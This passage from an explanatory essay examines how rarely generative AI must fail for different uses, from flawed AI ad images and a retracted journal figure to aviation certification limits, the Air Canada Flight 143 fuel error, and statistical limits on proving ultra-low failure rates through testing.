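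Customers blamed REI. One commenter quoted in PetaPixel's *Cycling Brand is Mocked Over AI Image of Handlebars* (2026) concluded that nobody had looked at the picture before it went out. That may well be true, since a tool that changes an advertisement after the advertiser has approved it bypasses the usual check. In the rule, d then falls towards zero without the advertiser knowing.

Meta then changed its terms. From 30 October 2026, advertisers are "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change, including features that Meta turns on (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, based on reporting by Adweek). The earlier terms covered tools that the advertiser chose to use. The new terms separate B from C, so Meta can gain from an automatic feature whose errors cost its customers more than the feature is worth to them, at least until enough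 customers leave.

Such errors can also cost money directly. In November 2026, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's tools had offered shoppers discounts even where the advertiser had turned promotions off. A shop can delete a picture of an impossible bicycle, but it may have to honour a discount or disappoint the customers who saw it.

### Objections to AI use itself

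Some audiences object to AI-made pictures whether or not they contain mistakes. In 2026, Myer's Bagels, a shop in Vermont, posted advertisements that mixed real photographs with AI-generated images. Customers criticised the use of AI, and the shop removed the images and apologised. The owner, Adam Jones, has no full-time marketing staff and had hoped to save effort. He plans to keep using AI, but more carefully on social media, according to PetaPixel's *Bagel Shop Removes AI-Generated Images After Customer Backlash* (2026).

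One can add this cost to the rule as a separate term, A:

B > p(1 − d)C + r + A.

A better generator reduces p but leaves A unchanged. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a visible error is often how people discover that a company used AI. Pearl Abyss's apology over the merged horses in Crimson Desert was mainly for not disclosing its use of AI, and hardly at all for the bad anatomy. People also punish suspected use, as when Warhammer fans blamed AI for a six-fingered soldier drawn by a human artist.

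Pixel Envy's *A.I. Mistakes Are Way Weirder Than Human Mistakes* offers a reason for the objection. A camera crew accidentally shown in a reflection reminds viewers that people made the film, while a body melting into another reminds them that perhaps nobody made that part of the work. This is one blogger's view of art, and opinion is divided. Mike Ybarra, a former head of the games company Blizzard, asked why Pearl Abyss needed to apologise, since he expects every video game to use AI.

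### Choosing the best of many outputs

Entertainment producers can reduce errors by generating many versions and keeping the best. This works well when a flaw is visible and a rejected picture costs almost nothing. For example, anyone can check a drawn hand by counting its fingers. If a generator draws hands wrong half the time, the chance that ten independent attempts are all wrong is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

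If nobody can see the flaw, more attempts do not help. Someone who picks the most attractive of 100 anatomical drawings, without knowing the anatomy, is choosing for attractiveness and may still get a false nerve. For a check that passes every good picture and catches a share d of the bad ones, the share of accepted pictures that are wrong is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The table shows how much this depends on the generator as well as on the check. The last two rows use 99.8%, the share of hand-surgery pictures in which Duggan and colleagues found some invented anatomy.

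| Error rate before checking, % | Errors caught, % | Error rate among accepted pictures, % |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 90 | 9 |
| 99.8 | 90 | 98 |
| 99.8 | 99.9 | 33 |

In the last row, the reviewer misses only one bad picture in 1,000, yet a third of the accepted pictures are wrong because so few of the pictures are good. The reviewer would also have to look at more than 300 pictures for each one accepted.

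Film is harder to check than a single picture because its shots have to match. About 100 people worked on Coca-Cola's 2025 campaign, and specialists generated and refined more than 70,000 clips, according to ContentGrip's *Coca-Cola’s AI holiday ad sparks backlash again* (2025). The trucks still gained and lost wheels from scene to scene. A reviewer who watched one clip at a time could have approved a truck with six wheels and another with eight, since each looks plausible alone.

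Extra work did not save another advertisement either. Ten people spent five weeks on a Christmas film for McDonald's Netherlands, with what its makers called countless takes. Viewers still found distorted faces and bodies that twisted into themselves. *Watch the AI-generated Christmas ad McDonald's pulled after massive backlash* (Thubron, 2025) reports that McDonald's withdrew the film in December 2025. The weeks of labour also raise r, which reduces the saving that made AI attractive.

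In 2025, an AI-powered Coca-Cola campaign made another kind of error when it apparently credited the novelist J. G. Ballard with a book that does not exist. The words came from a collection of his interviews published after his death, according to *An AI-powered Coca-Cola ad campaign mistakenly invented a book* (Nolan, 2025). A reviewer could not have found this mistake just by looking at the advertisement and would have had to look up the title.

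### An impossible rat in a scientific journal

A mistake in a scientific paper is more serious than one in an advertisement but less serious than one in a surgical guide. It injures nobody directly, but other researchers may rely on it. On 13 February 2024, the journal Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology published a review of research on sperm stem cells. One figure showed a rat with a penis larger than its body, beside labels such as "testtomcels" and "dck". Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal* reports that the researchers had credited the image generator Midjourney.

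Readers noticed at once, and the journal retracted the paper three days after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (2024), cites concerns about the AI-generated figures and a failure to meet the journal's standards of rigour. This was quick for scientific publishing, and the figure was so absurd that it probably misled no one.

The peer review had partly worked. According to *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024), one reviewer raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes. The authors did not respond, and the journal published the paper anyway. An ignored warning has the same effect as no warning, even though the organisation has paid for the check, so the d in the rule should count only errors that someone catches and then corrects.

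The rat was also the least dangerous picture in the paper. Three more figures were supposed to show signalling pathways, the chains of chemical reactions by which cells respond to their surroundings. Anyone outside the specialty would find it hard to recognise a false arrow in such a diagram. A paper with only that kind of error might have stayed in the literature for years, and other researchers might have planned experiments based on it.

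### Failed candidates in protein design

In some kinds of research, such as protein design, generated errors do almost no harm because the researchers expect most outputs to fail. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it can do. Suppose a team wants a protein that attaches to a virus. A diffusion model trained on known protein structures can generate new shapes that might fit. A second program selects amino acids that should fold into each shape, and a third predicts whether they will. The team then makes the most promising candidates in the laboratory and tests whether they attach.

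When a candidate protein fails, the team discards it and loses some materials and time. If each candidate has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 candidates give a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. An error rate of 99% is then tolerable if the successful protein is worth more than the 300 tests.

The researchers also want the model to depart from its examples, because a program that only copied known proteins would be useless to them. Original and faulty outputs both come from imperfect learning, as Kamb and Ganguli showed for pictures. An unfamiliar arrangement in a protein may be worthless or may be what the team is looking for, and the laboratory test can show which.

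That test measures what the molecule does, so it avoids a weakness of using a second AI system to inspect the first one's work. The two systems may have picked up the same mistaken expectation from similar training data. Dai and colleagues describe the general arrangement, in which having an external checker means that the generator only makes proposals and a separate procedure has to decide which of them to use.

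A test protects only against the faults it measures. A protein that attaches firmly to a virus in a dish may still be poisonous or provoke a dangerous immune reaction. Drug developers therefore test promising molecules on cells and animals before they give them to volunteers, and a failure is more serious at each stage. The volunteers have at least agreed to the risk, but harmful effects too rare to appear in the trials are discovered in patients who later take the drug.

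## How rare must a failure be in aviation?

The worse a failure's effects would be, the less often aviation authorities allow it to happen. They leave it to the airline to decide how often a seat-back screen may break. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and it must take more than one fault to cause it.

These limits cover the systems and equipment of large aircraft. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards states them in words. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adds numerical values and describes ways to show that a design complies, though manufacturers may propose others. The European rule, *CS 25.1309 Equipment, systems and installations* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also applies to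 any installed equipment or system, apart from listed exceptions. The two authorities use the same classes and probabilities.

### Classes of failure condition

A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The manufacturer lists the possible failure conditions, grades each by severity and has to show that the serious ones are rare enough. The last column of the table shows how often a single condition would occur in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 75,000 hours, if it occurred at the highest rate allowed.

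| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Occurrences in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 750 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | 1 in 10 million | 7.5 |
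| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 0.075 |

The numbers roughly match the FAA's verbal definitions. A hazardous condition may occur a few times in the life of all aircraft of a type, and a catastrophic one should not occur at all. In the example fleet, a catastrophic condition at its probability limit has about a 7% chance of occurring. A fifth class, for failures with no safety effect, has no limit.

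Failure data are imprecise, so for the two most severe classes the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit. But an acceptable figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A manufacturer also cannot make a brief risk look smaller by averaging it over a long flight. If a failure matters only during landing, its probability per landing counts as its probability per hour.

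The grade depends on how the system is used. A language model has no safety effect when it writes film descriptions for passengers, but the same model could contribute to a catastrophe if pilots relied on it for altitudes.

### Where the billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, earlier European guidance, gives the same rate, based on historical evidence. The British authority estimated that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so all systems together should cause fewer than one per ten million flight hours.

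The Concorde standard gave no number for individual catastrophic failure conditions. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, however, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was an assumption. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions could therefore meet the limit for each one and still exceed the authority's original total limit. The FAA defends the numbers because aircraft that combine them with fail-safe design have had an acceptable record. It adds that they are not targets for the accident rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA also plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

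### Single failures and shared causes

Engineers have to assume that any single element of an aircraft may fail on any flight, however low its calculated probability of failure, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would agree they would not happen, but it does not accept a probability calculation as proof of that.

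Designers therefore add backups. If two independent channels each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, both fail on one flight in ten billion. But if one in 100 failures affects both channels, perhaps because they share a power supply, the probability of losing both rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include a sensor that feeds several systems, leaking fluid, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance.

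A backup can also fail unnoticed long before anyone needs it. Suppose a backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours. The chance that it is already broken is then at most about 100/100,000, or one in 1,000. To keep both systems from failing together more than once in a billion hours, the main system may fail no more than once in a million hours. If mechanics tested the backup only every 1,000 hours, the main system would have to be ten times more reliable.

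Pilots are a further defence, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on their errors. Instead, the manufacturer has to verify that the crew will recognise the signs of a failure and can reasonably respond in time. If they can, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that they will. Otherwise, it has to change the task or the system. Generative models fit this scheme badly, because a fluent wrong sentence gives no sign of failure and, as the Princeton tests showed, a model's stated confidence is a poor warning of error.

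### Assurance levels for software

The maker of a metal part can use data on earlier parts to estimate how often it will crack or wear out. Software does not wear out. Its faults usually recur with the same input, so the failure rate depends on how often that input arrives, which may be unknown. A backup computer running the same program will fail on the same input.

For simple systems, engineers can test every case. The FAA accepts that testing every case is impossible or impractical for complex systems, and allows manufacturers to use "development assurance" instead. This means planned steps to find and correct errors during development, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. For software, the FAA refers manufacturers to DO-178, a standard from the aviation standards body RTCA. The current edition, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the worst failure condition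 to which an error could contribute. The level determines, among other things, how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst failure condition | What the tests have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As for level B, and each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement runs, and every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement runs |
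| D | Minor | The requirements, with no measure of code coverage |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing under this standard |

A simple program shows the difference between levels A and B. It should sound a warning if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Testing it with the aircraft low and the gear up, and then with the aircraft high and the gear down, produces both possible outcomes, a warning and no warning. But the program would pass both tests even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A also requires a test in which only one of the conditions is true. With the aircraft low and the gear down, the faulty program would sound a false warning, revealing the mistake.

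At the higher levels, engineers also have to trace each requirement through more detailed requirements to the code and the tests, and back again. They must justify or remove code that serves no requirement. Reviewers check each stage, and for the most critical software, someone other than the author must do many of these checks. The standard does not assign a failure rate to any level, so Level A means that people have examined the software very thoroughly, not that they have measured its failure rate at one in a billion hours.

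A trained network can satisfy part of this. Engineers can write requirements for its task, and they can apply every step to the ordinary code that carries out its arithmetic. But they cannot trace a requirement such as "transcribe the altitude correctly" to particular numbers inside the network, because training spreads the ability across millions or billions of them. For the same reason, a reviewer cannot tell whether any one of those numbers is right.

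The coverage requirement has a different problem, which is that a network can meet it too easily. The program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test sentence may run nearly every line of code, even if the output is wrong. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the program will handle the next sentence correctly. Authorities are developing other ways to approve such systems. Measuring the error rate directly would require an enormous amount of testing because the limits are so low.

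### The fuel calculation on Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, a Boeing 767 ran out of fuel over Canada because its crew and mechanics had used the wrong conversion factor in an otherwise correct calculation. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) traces how the mistake got past several checks.

Air Canada had just begun to receive 767s, which measured fuel in kilograms. Most of its other aircraft used pounds, and fuel trucks delivered litres. Flight 143 was due to fly from Montreal to Edmonton with a stop in Ottawa. The aircraft's fuel-gauge processor was faulty, and a technician in Edmonton had got the gauges working by switching off one of the processor's two channels. In Montreal, another technician switched the channel back on for a test, which blanked the gauges. The fueller's arrival distracted him, and he forgot to switch the channel off again.

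After speaking to the pilot who had brought the aircraft in, Captain Pearson believed that it had been flying without gauges since the previous day, so the blank displays looked normal to him. Air Canada's minimum equipment list, which states what may be out of order at departure, required at least two of the three gauges to work. Pearson read it, but he believed that the maintenance department could overrule the list and, mistakenly, that it had done so. The crew and the mechanics had to work out the fuel load by hand.

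Mechanics measured the depth of the fuel with sticks under the wings and found that the tanks held 7,682 litres. The crew asked the fueller for the factor to convert this to a weight and received 1.77. A litre of jet fuel weighs about 1.77 pounds, or about 0.8 kilograms, so the factor was right only for aircraft that measured fuel in pounds, which were most of the fleet. The table compares Lockwood's reconstruction of the calculation with the correct one.

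| Step | What the crew worked out | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the fuel on board | 13,597 kg | 6,180 kg |
| Minimum for the flight | 22,300 kg | 22,300 kg |
| Weight still to add | 8,703 kg | 16,120 kg |
| Volume to add | 4,916 litres | 20,036 litres |

At the fueller's suggestion, they rounded the order up to 5,000 litres. The aircraft left with roughly 10,200 kilograms, less than half the minimum.

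Nobody who did the calculation in Montreal had been trained to do it. One technician thought the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he ran out of paper and left the work to the others. Pearson checked the figures with his flight computer and said the arithmetic looked correct, which it was. The crew did not consult their operations manual, which contained the right formula and a density of 0.80.

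In Ottawa, mechanics measured the tanks again and found 11,430 litres. Pearson asked for the conversion factor, received 1.78 and calculated that he had more than 20,000 units of fuel. The crew accepted this figure because it was about what they expected after the short flight from Montreal. Aviation Safety Network, which records air accidents, puts the true amount at 9,144 kilograms.

That evening, at 41,000 feet, a low fuel pressure warning came on. Within minutes both engines had stopped and the electronic displays had gone blank, leaving the pilots with a few standby instruments. Pearson, a skilled glider pilot, steered for a disused air base at Gimli in Manitoba. He had no power to extend the wing flaps that normally slow an aircraft for landing, so he tilted it into a sideways slip to lose height and speed. The aircraft touched down within 800 feet of the start of the runway. The nose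 wheel had not locked, so the nose scraped along the concrete, which helped stop the aircraft before it reached families camping at the far end. All 61 passengers and eight crew survived, according to the FAA's *Boeing 767-233 Air Canada Flight 143, C-GAUN*.

### How the wrong figure passed the checks

Air Canada's lawyer told the inquiry that the airline had three safety nets: accurate gauges, an equipment list that forbade departure without them, and a manual measurement that would give the right amount of fuel if an aircraft left anyway. He argued that the three had failed for unrelated reasons. That would have been very unlikely. If three independent defences each fail once in 1,000 flights, all three fail together only once in a billion flights.

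Lockwood disagreed that the reasons were unrelated. The captain consulted the equipment list because the gauges were blank, and his decision to fly despite the list made the flight depend on the hand calculation. If the first defence fails on one flight in 1,000, and each of the other two then fails half the time because of the confusion, all three fail on one flight in 4,000. Even so, any one of them could have prevented the accident. In Edmonton that morning, with the same faulty processor, the fueller and the previous captain both knew how to convert litres to kilograms and got the fuel load right.

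The check after refuelling in Montreal could not have caught the wrong conversion factor. Let F be the weight of fuel needed, V the number of litres already in the tanks and k the conversion factor. The crew ordered F/k − V litres, which brought the total to F/k litres. To confirm the load, they multiplied this total by k, which gives F whatever the value of k. The check could have revealed a misread stick or a faulty pump. In Ottawa the mechanics took a new measurement, but the captain multiplied it by nearly the same wrong factor. The factor was therefore a common cause of failure in the original calculation and both checks.

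A more absurd mistake would have been safer, because people who only check whether a number looks right will miss errors that produce plausible figures. With a factor of 0.08, the crew would have had to order about 271,000 litres, far more than the aircraft can carry. With 17.7, the fuel already on board would have seemed to weigh 136 tonnes, about six times what the flight needed. The actual mistake made every weight 2.2 times too large, which kept the figures within a familiar range.

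Language models are prone to this kind of error. GPT-4, for example, produced sensible but wrong decodings of ciphers. If a model transcribes an altitude incorrectly, it will probably write another altitude that aircraft use.

The Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations* called for a single unit throughout the airline and treated the choice between metric and imperial as secondary. Using a single unit removes the common cause, whereas another check with the same conversion factor would have added work without adding protection.

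### One wrong clearance in 1,000

An illustrative example with assumed numbers shows how a small error rate adds up. Suppose that an assistant in the cockpit turns air traffic control's spoken clearances into text. A clearance is a permission or instruction, for example to climb to a certain altitude. The assistant gets one clearance in 1,000 wrong, each flight receives 50 clearances, and there are 45,000 flights a day. The number of errors is then

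45,000 × 50 × 1/1,000 = 2,250 a day.

Most of these errors would do no harm, and some would only misspell a name. A pilot who tuned to a wrong radio frequency would soon notice that the expected controller did not answer. Pilots also hear the clearance themselves and read it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Even an aircraft at the wrong altitude will usually have no other aircraft near it.

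However, making most errors harmless would fall far short of the limits. If these defences made 9,999 of every 10,000 errors harmless, about 82 dangerous ones a year would remain. If the average flight lasts two hours, there are 90,000 flight hours a day, and a limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours allows one in about 30 years. In that time the assistant would make 25 million errors, and the other defences would have to stop all but one of them from causing a catastrophe. If the worst result were hazardous rather than catastrophic, they could let through one error in 250,000.

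A manufacturer couldn't simply claim such a success rate for pilots, given the FAA's position on crew errors. It would have to show that pilots recognise a wrong clearance even though nothing on the screen flags it. The dangerous errors are also the hardest to notice. On a poor radio, "one one thousand" (11,000 feet) sounds much like "one zero thousand" (10,000 feet), and two aircraft are often separated vertically by only 1,000 feet.

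The assistant could also weaken the checks that would otherwise catch its errors. Because a pilot would see an error on only about one flight in 20, they might start to read the text instead of listening to the radio. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The pilot would then read the assistant's mistake back to the controller, who might still catch it. But if the controller relied on the same model to transcribe the reply, it could change the wrong altitude back to the expected one, and neither screen would show anything unexpected.

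## Can testing show that a generative model fails rarely enough?

Testing can quickly show that a generative model fails too often. A few thousand recordings would be enough to reveal that a cockpit assistant gets one clearance in 1,000 wrong. Showing that a better assistant meets the limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, takes far longer. At the 90,000 flight hours a day assumed in that example, the test would take about 91 years, and the assistant would have to complete it without any catastrophic failure.

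### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can work out the failure rate at which such a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

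p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs nearly 60% more trials, about 470 in total, to support the same claim.

The rule also works for hours of operation. Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. A single unit running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 units would need about 342 years.

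Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about ten billion hours. The table gives the average wait for the first failure.

| Copies on test | Average wait, years |
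|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 114 |

Fixing bugs during testing still leaves the required testing time too long. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the failure rate required of a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second. The program would reach that rate after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

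Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that common faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In the figures they give for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

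Computers can run some tests faster than real time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

The cockpit assistant shows how large these problems can be. Suppose, pessimistically, that any wrong clearance could cause a catastrophe. At 25 clearances per flight hour, three billion flight hours would include 75 billion clearances. A thousand computers that each transcribed ten a second would finish in 87 days. But someone would also have to establish what the controller really said in each recording, which at five seconds per recording would take about 52,000 years of full-time work. Artificial recordings would come with the right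 answer, but a perfect result on them would be weak evidence of how the assistant performs with real radios.

### Evidence other than testing

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone, since they also know how a system was built and how similar ones have performed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayes' rule to work out how much such knowledge can add. They started with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t hours without one at

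t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance is one half when t equals t₀, so an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours first. A favourable prior opinion can replace some of the testing, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that opinion. If the goal is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000, the observer must essentially have believed from the start that the system was that reliable.

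A developer's record is weak evidence that a new system will fail rarely enough. If all n of a team's earlier products met the requirement and the observer had no prior opinion, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but not that the description is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that several kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one of them, but judged that this claim still fell short of what some real applications needed, often by several orders of magnitude.

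They set no universal limit, though, and in 2011 they objected to readers who said they had. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini themselves gave the best reply to the testing argument. They wrote that careful development is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, which is different from evidence that it fails at some low rate. A program without faults will never fail, however long it runs. If a program is short and has a precise specification, reviewers might have good reason to think it probably has no faults, and a 342,000-year test would be unnecessary.

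This argument can't be used for a generative model, because its developers already know that it makes errors. They have to claim a low failure rate instead of no faults, and a low rate takes a long time to demonstrate.

Written safety arguments also have a mixed record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that the expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong", though he does not blame dishonesty.

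### Open-ended inputs, changing use and updates

The rule of three assumes that the test resembles actual use. A flight-control program receives a fixed set of measurements, each within a known range, whereas a language model accepts any text its users choose to write. The Princeton tests showed that an agent can fail a task it has already completed if someone rewords the request or merely repeats it.

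The way people use a system also changes over time. Pilots who came to trust the assistant might start using it on noisier frequencies or for messages that nobody had tested. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's measured reliability applies only to the environment it was measured in, and that nobody knew how to convert it to another.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies update generative models often. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that evidence is no longer valid when the model, its source documents or its tools change. A new set of instructions can be enough to invalidate it, as the car-wash question showed. If a company replaced its model every six months, it would have to accumulate the three billion hours within that time, which would require about 680,000 copies running continuously.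 The company could keep one version unchanged for longer, but it would also keep that version's known errors.

Pan and colleagues recommend a "reliability case", a written argument that states the system's purpose, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the test results and which changes require new tests. They also recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers feed in corrupted data or make tools fail. This finds weak points sooner, but it is much less useful for calculating how often the system will fail in ordinary use, because testers would also need to know how often each of those conditions ordinarily occurs.

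### From 50% success to 99.9%

Developers often report AI progress at success rates far below what a safety-critical use needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent should complete half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

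A simple model shows what a 16-hour horizon might imply at stricter levels. Suppose that the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/16).

Solving for t gives 5.2 hours at 80% success and about 83 seconds at 99.9%.

The measured figure at 80% is well below 5.2 hours, so the agent fails on shorter tasks more often than a constant chance per minute would predict. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve METR actually fits, in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the length rises. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 999 to 1 at 99.9%. The table extends a line through the two published figures, treating the first as exactly 16 hours.

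| Success rate | Constant chance of failure per minute | Curve through METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds |

Nobody has measured the last row. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the line is flatter and the 16-second figure is even lower. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, and eight successes in a row show only that the failure rate on that task is below about 31%.

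METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by early September 2026 it had no firmer figure for a longer horizon. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and the values shifted somewhat, mostly within the earlier margins of error. All the tasks in the original measurements involved software engineering or research, and METR warns in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. A 16-hour horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence of how long a model could transcribe radio messages without a mistake.

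### Estimating rare outputs

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024) did this for small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They specified how the input text was generated and estimated how often the model would produce a particular token on such input.

One approach is importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to trigger the rare token and then corrects for oversampling them. Suppose one text in ten million triggers it. A tester who makes such texts 1,000 times more common in the sample should find one in about 10,000 attempts, and counts it as one-thousandth of a case. The other approach records the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to values extreme enough to produce the token. In one comparison across eight kinds of text,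 the two importance-sampling methods had average errors of 2.2 and 3.3. The better extrapolation method had an error of 3.8, compared with 6.5 for always giving the same estimate.

These methods need an exact description of the inputs and a precise definition of the bad output. A computer can easily check whether a particular token appeared, but it is harder to check whether a sentence about a patient is false. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. This error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is. The paper also found that extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high.

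The same paper proposes estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If one input in ten gets past a first threshold, one in ten of those gets past a second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. Each one-in-ten probability is large enough to measure. This works only if some score shows that an input is getting closer to the failure, and there may be no such score for a model that writes a wrong altitude as fluently as a right one.

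*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query in a limited set will produce a specified behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The paper finds that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. In an invented example, it might be one in a million among 1,000 queries, one in 100,000 among 10,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 100,000. If this pattern continued, a developer should expect 100 million queries to include one with a one-in-ten chance of producing the behaviour.

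The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test included. If the method worked equally well for radio transcription, checking 75 million clearances might replace checking the 75 billion, although a forecast is weaker evidence than a completed test. The method can warn of a danger before it appears at scale, but only if someone has already thought of that danger and the queries in service resemble those in the test.

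### Adding a second model

A backup seems to make the long tests unnecessary. If two models each err on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, both err on only one input in 10,000. A few hundred trials would be enough to check each model's 1%. But if the second model repeats the first one's error 60% of the time, they make the same error on

0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006

of inputs, or one in 167. The second model then catches only 40% of the first one's errors.

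Engineers have tried to make ordinary software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions produce. Butler and Finelli calculated how often this fails with three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is about one in 93 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour.

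Butler and Finelli summarise a test of the assumption that versions fail independently, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986. The test ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, so if failures were independent, two versions should have failed together on about one input in two million. Shared failures were so much more frequent that Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

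Versions of a program written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, that two versions each have an even chance of failing on a hard input, independently of each other, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each version fails on 1% of all inputs. Both fail on a quarter of the hard ones, which is one in 200 of all inputs. If every input were equally hard, both would fail on only one in 10,000.

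A test that finds no shared failures offers little reassurance. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli imagined a case where two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. Even then, there would be about a 92% chance of seeing no shared failure in 100 years of testing.

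Language models have more in common than separately written programs do, because they learn from overlapping text by similar methods. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on existing tests and found that two models often chose the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between related models, and also between more accurate ones. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

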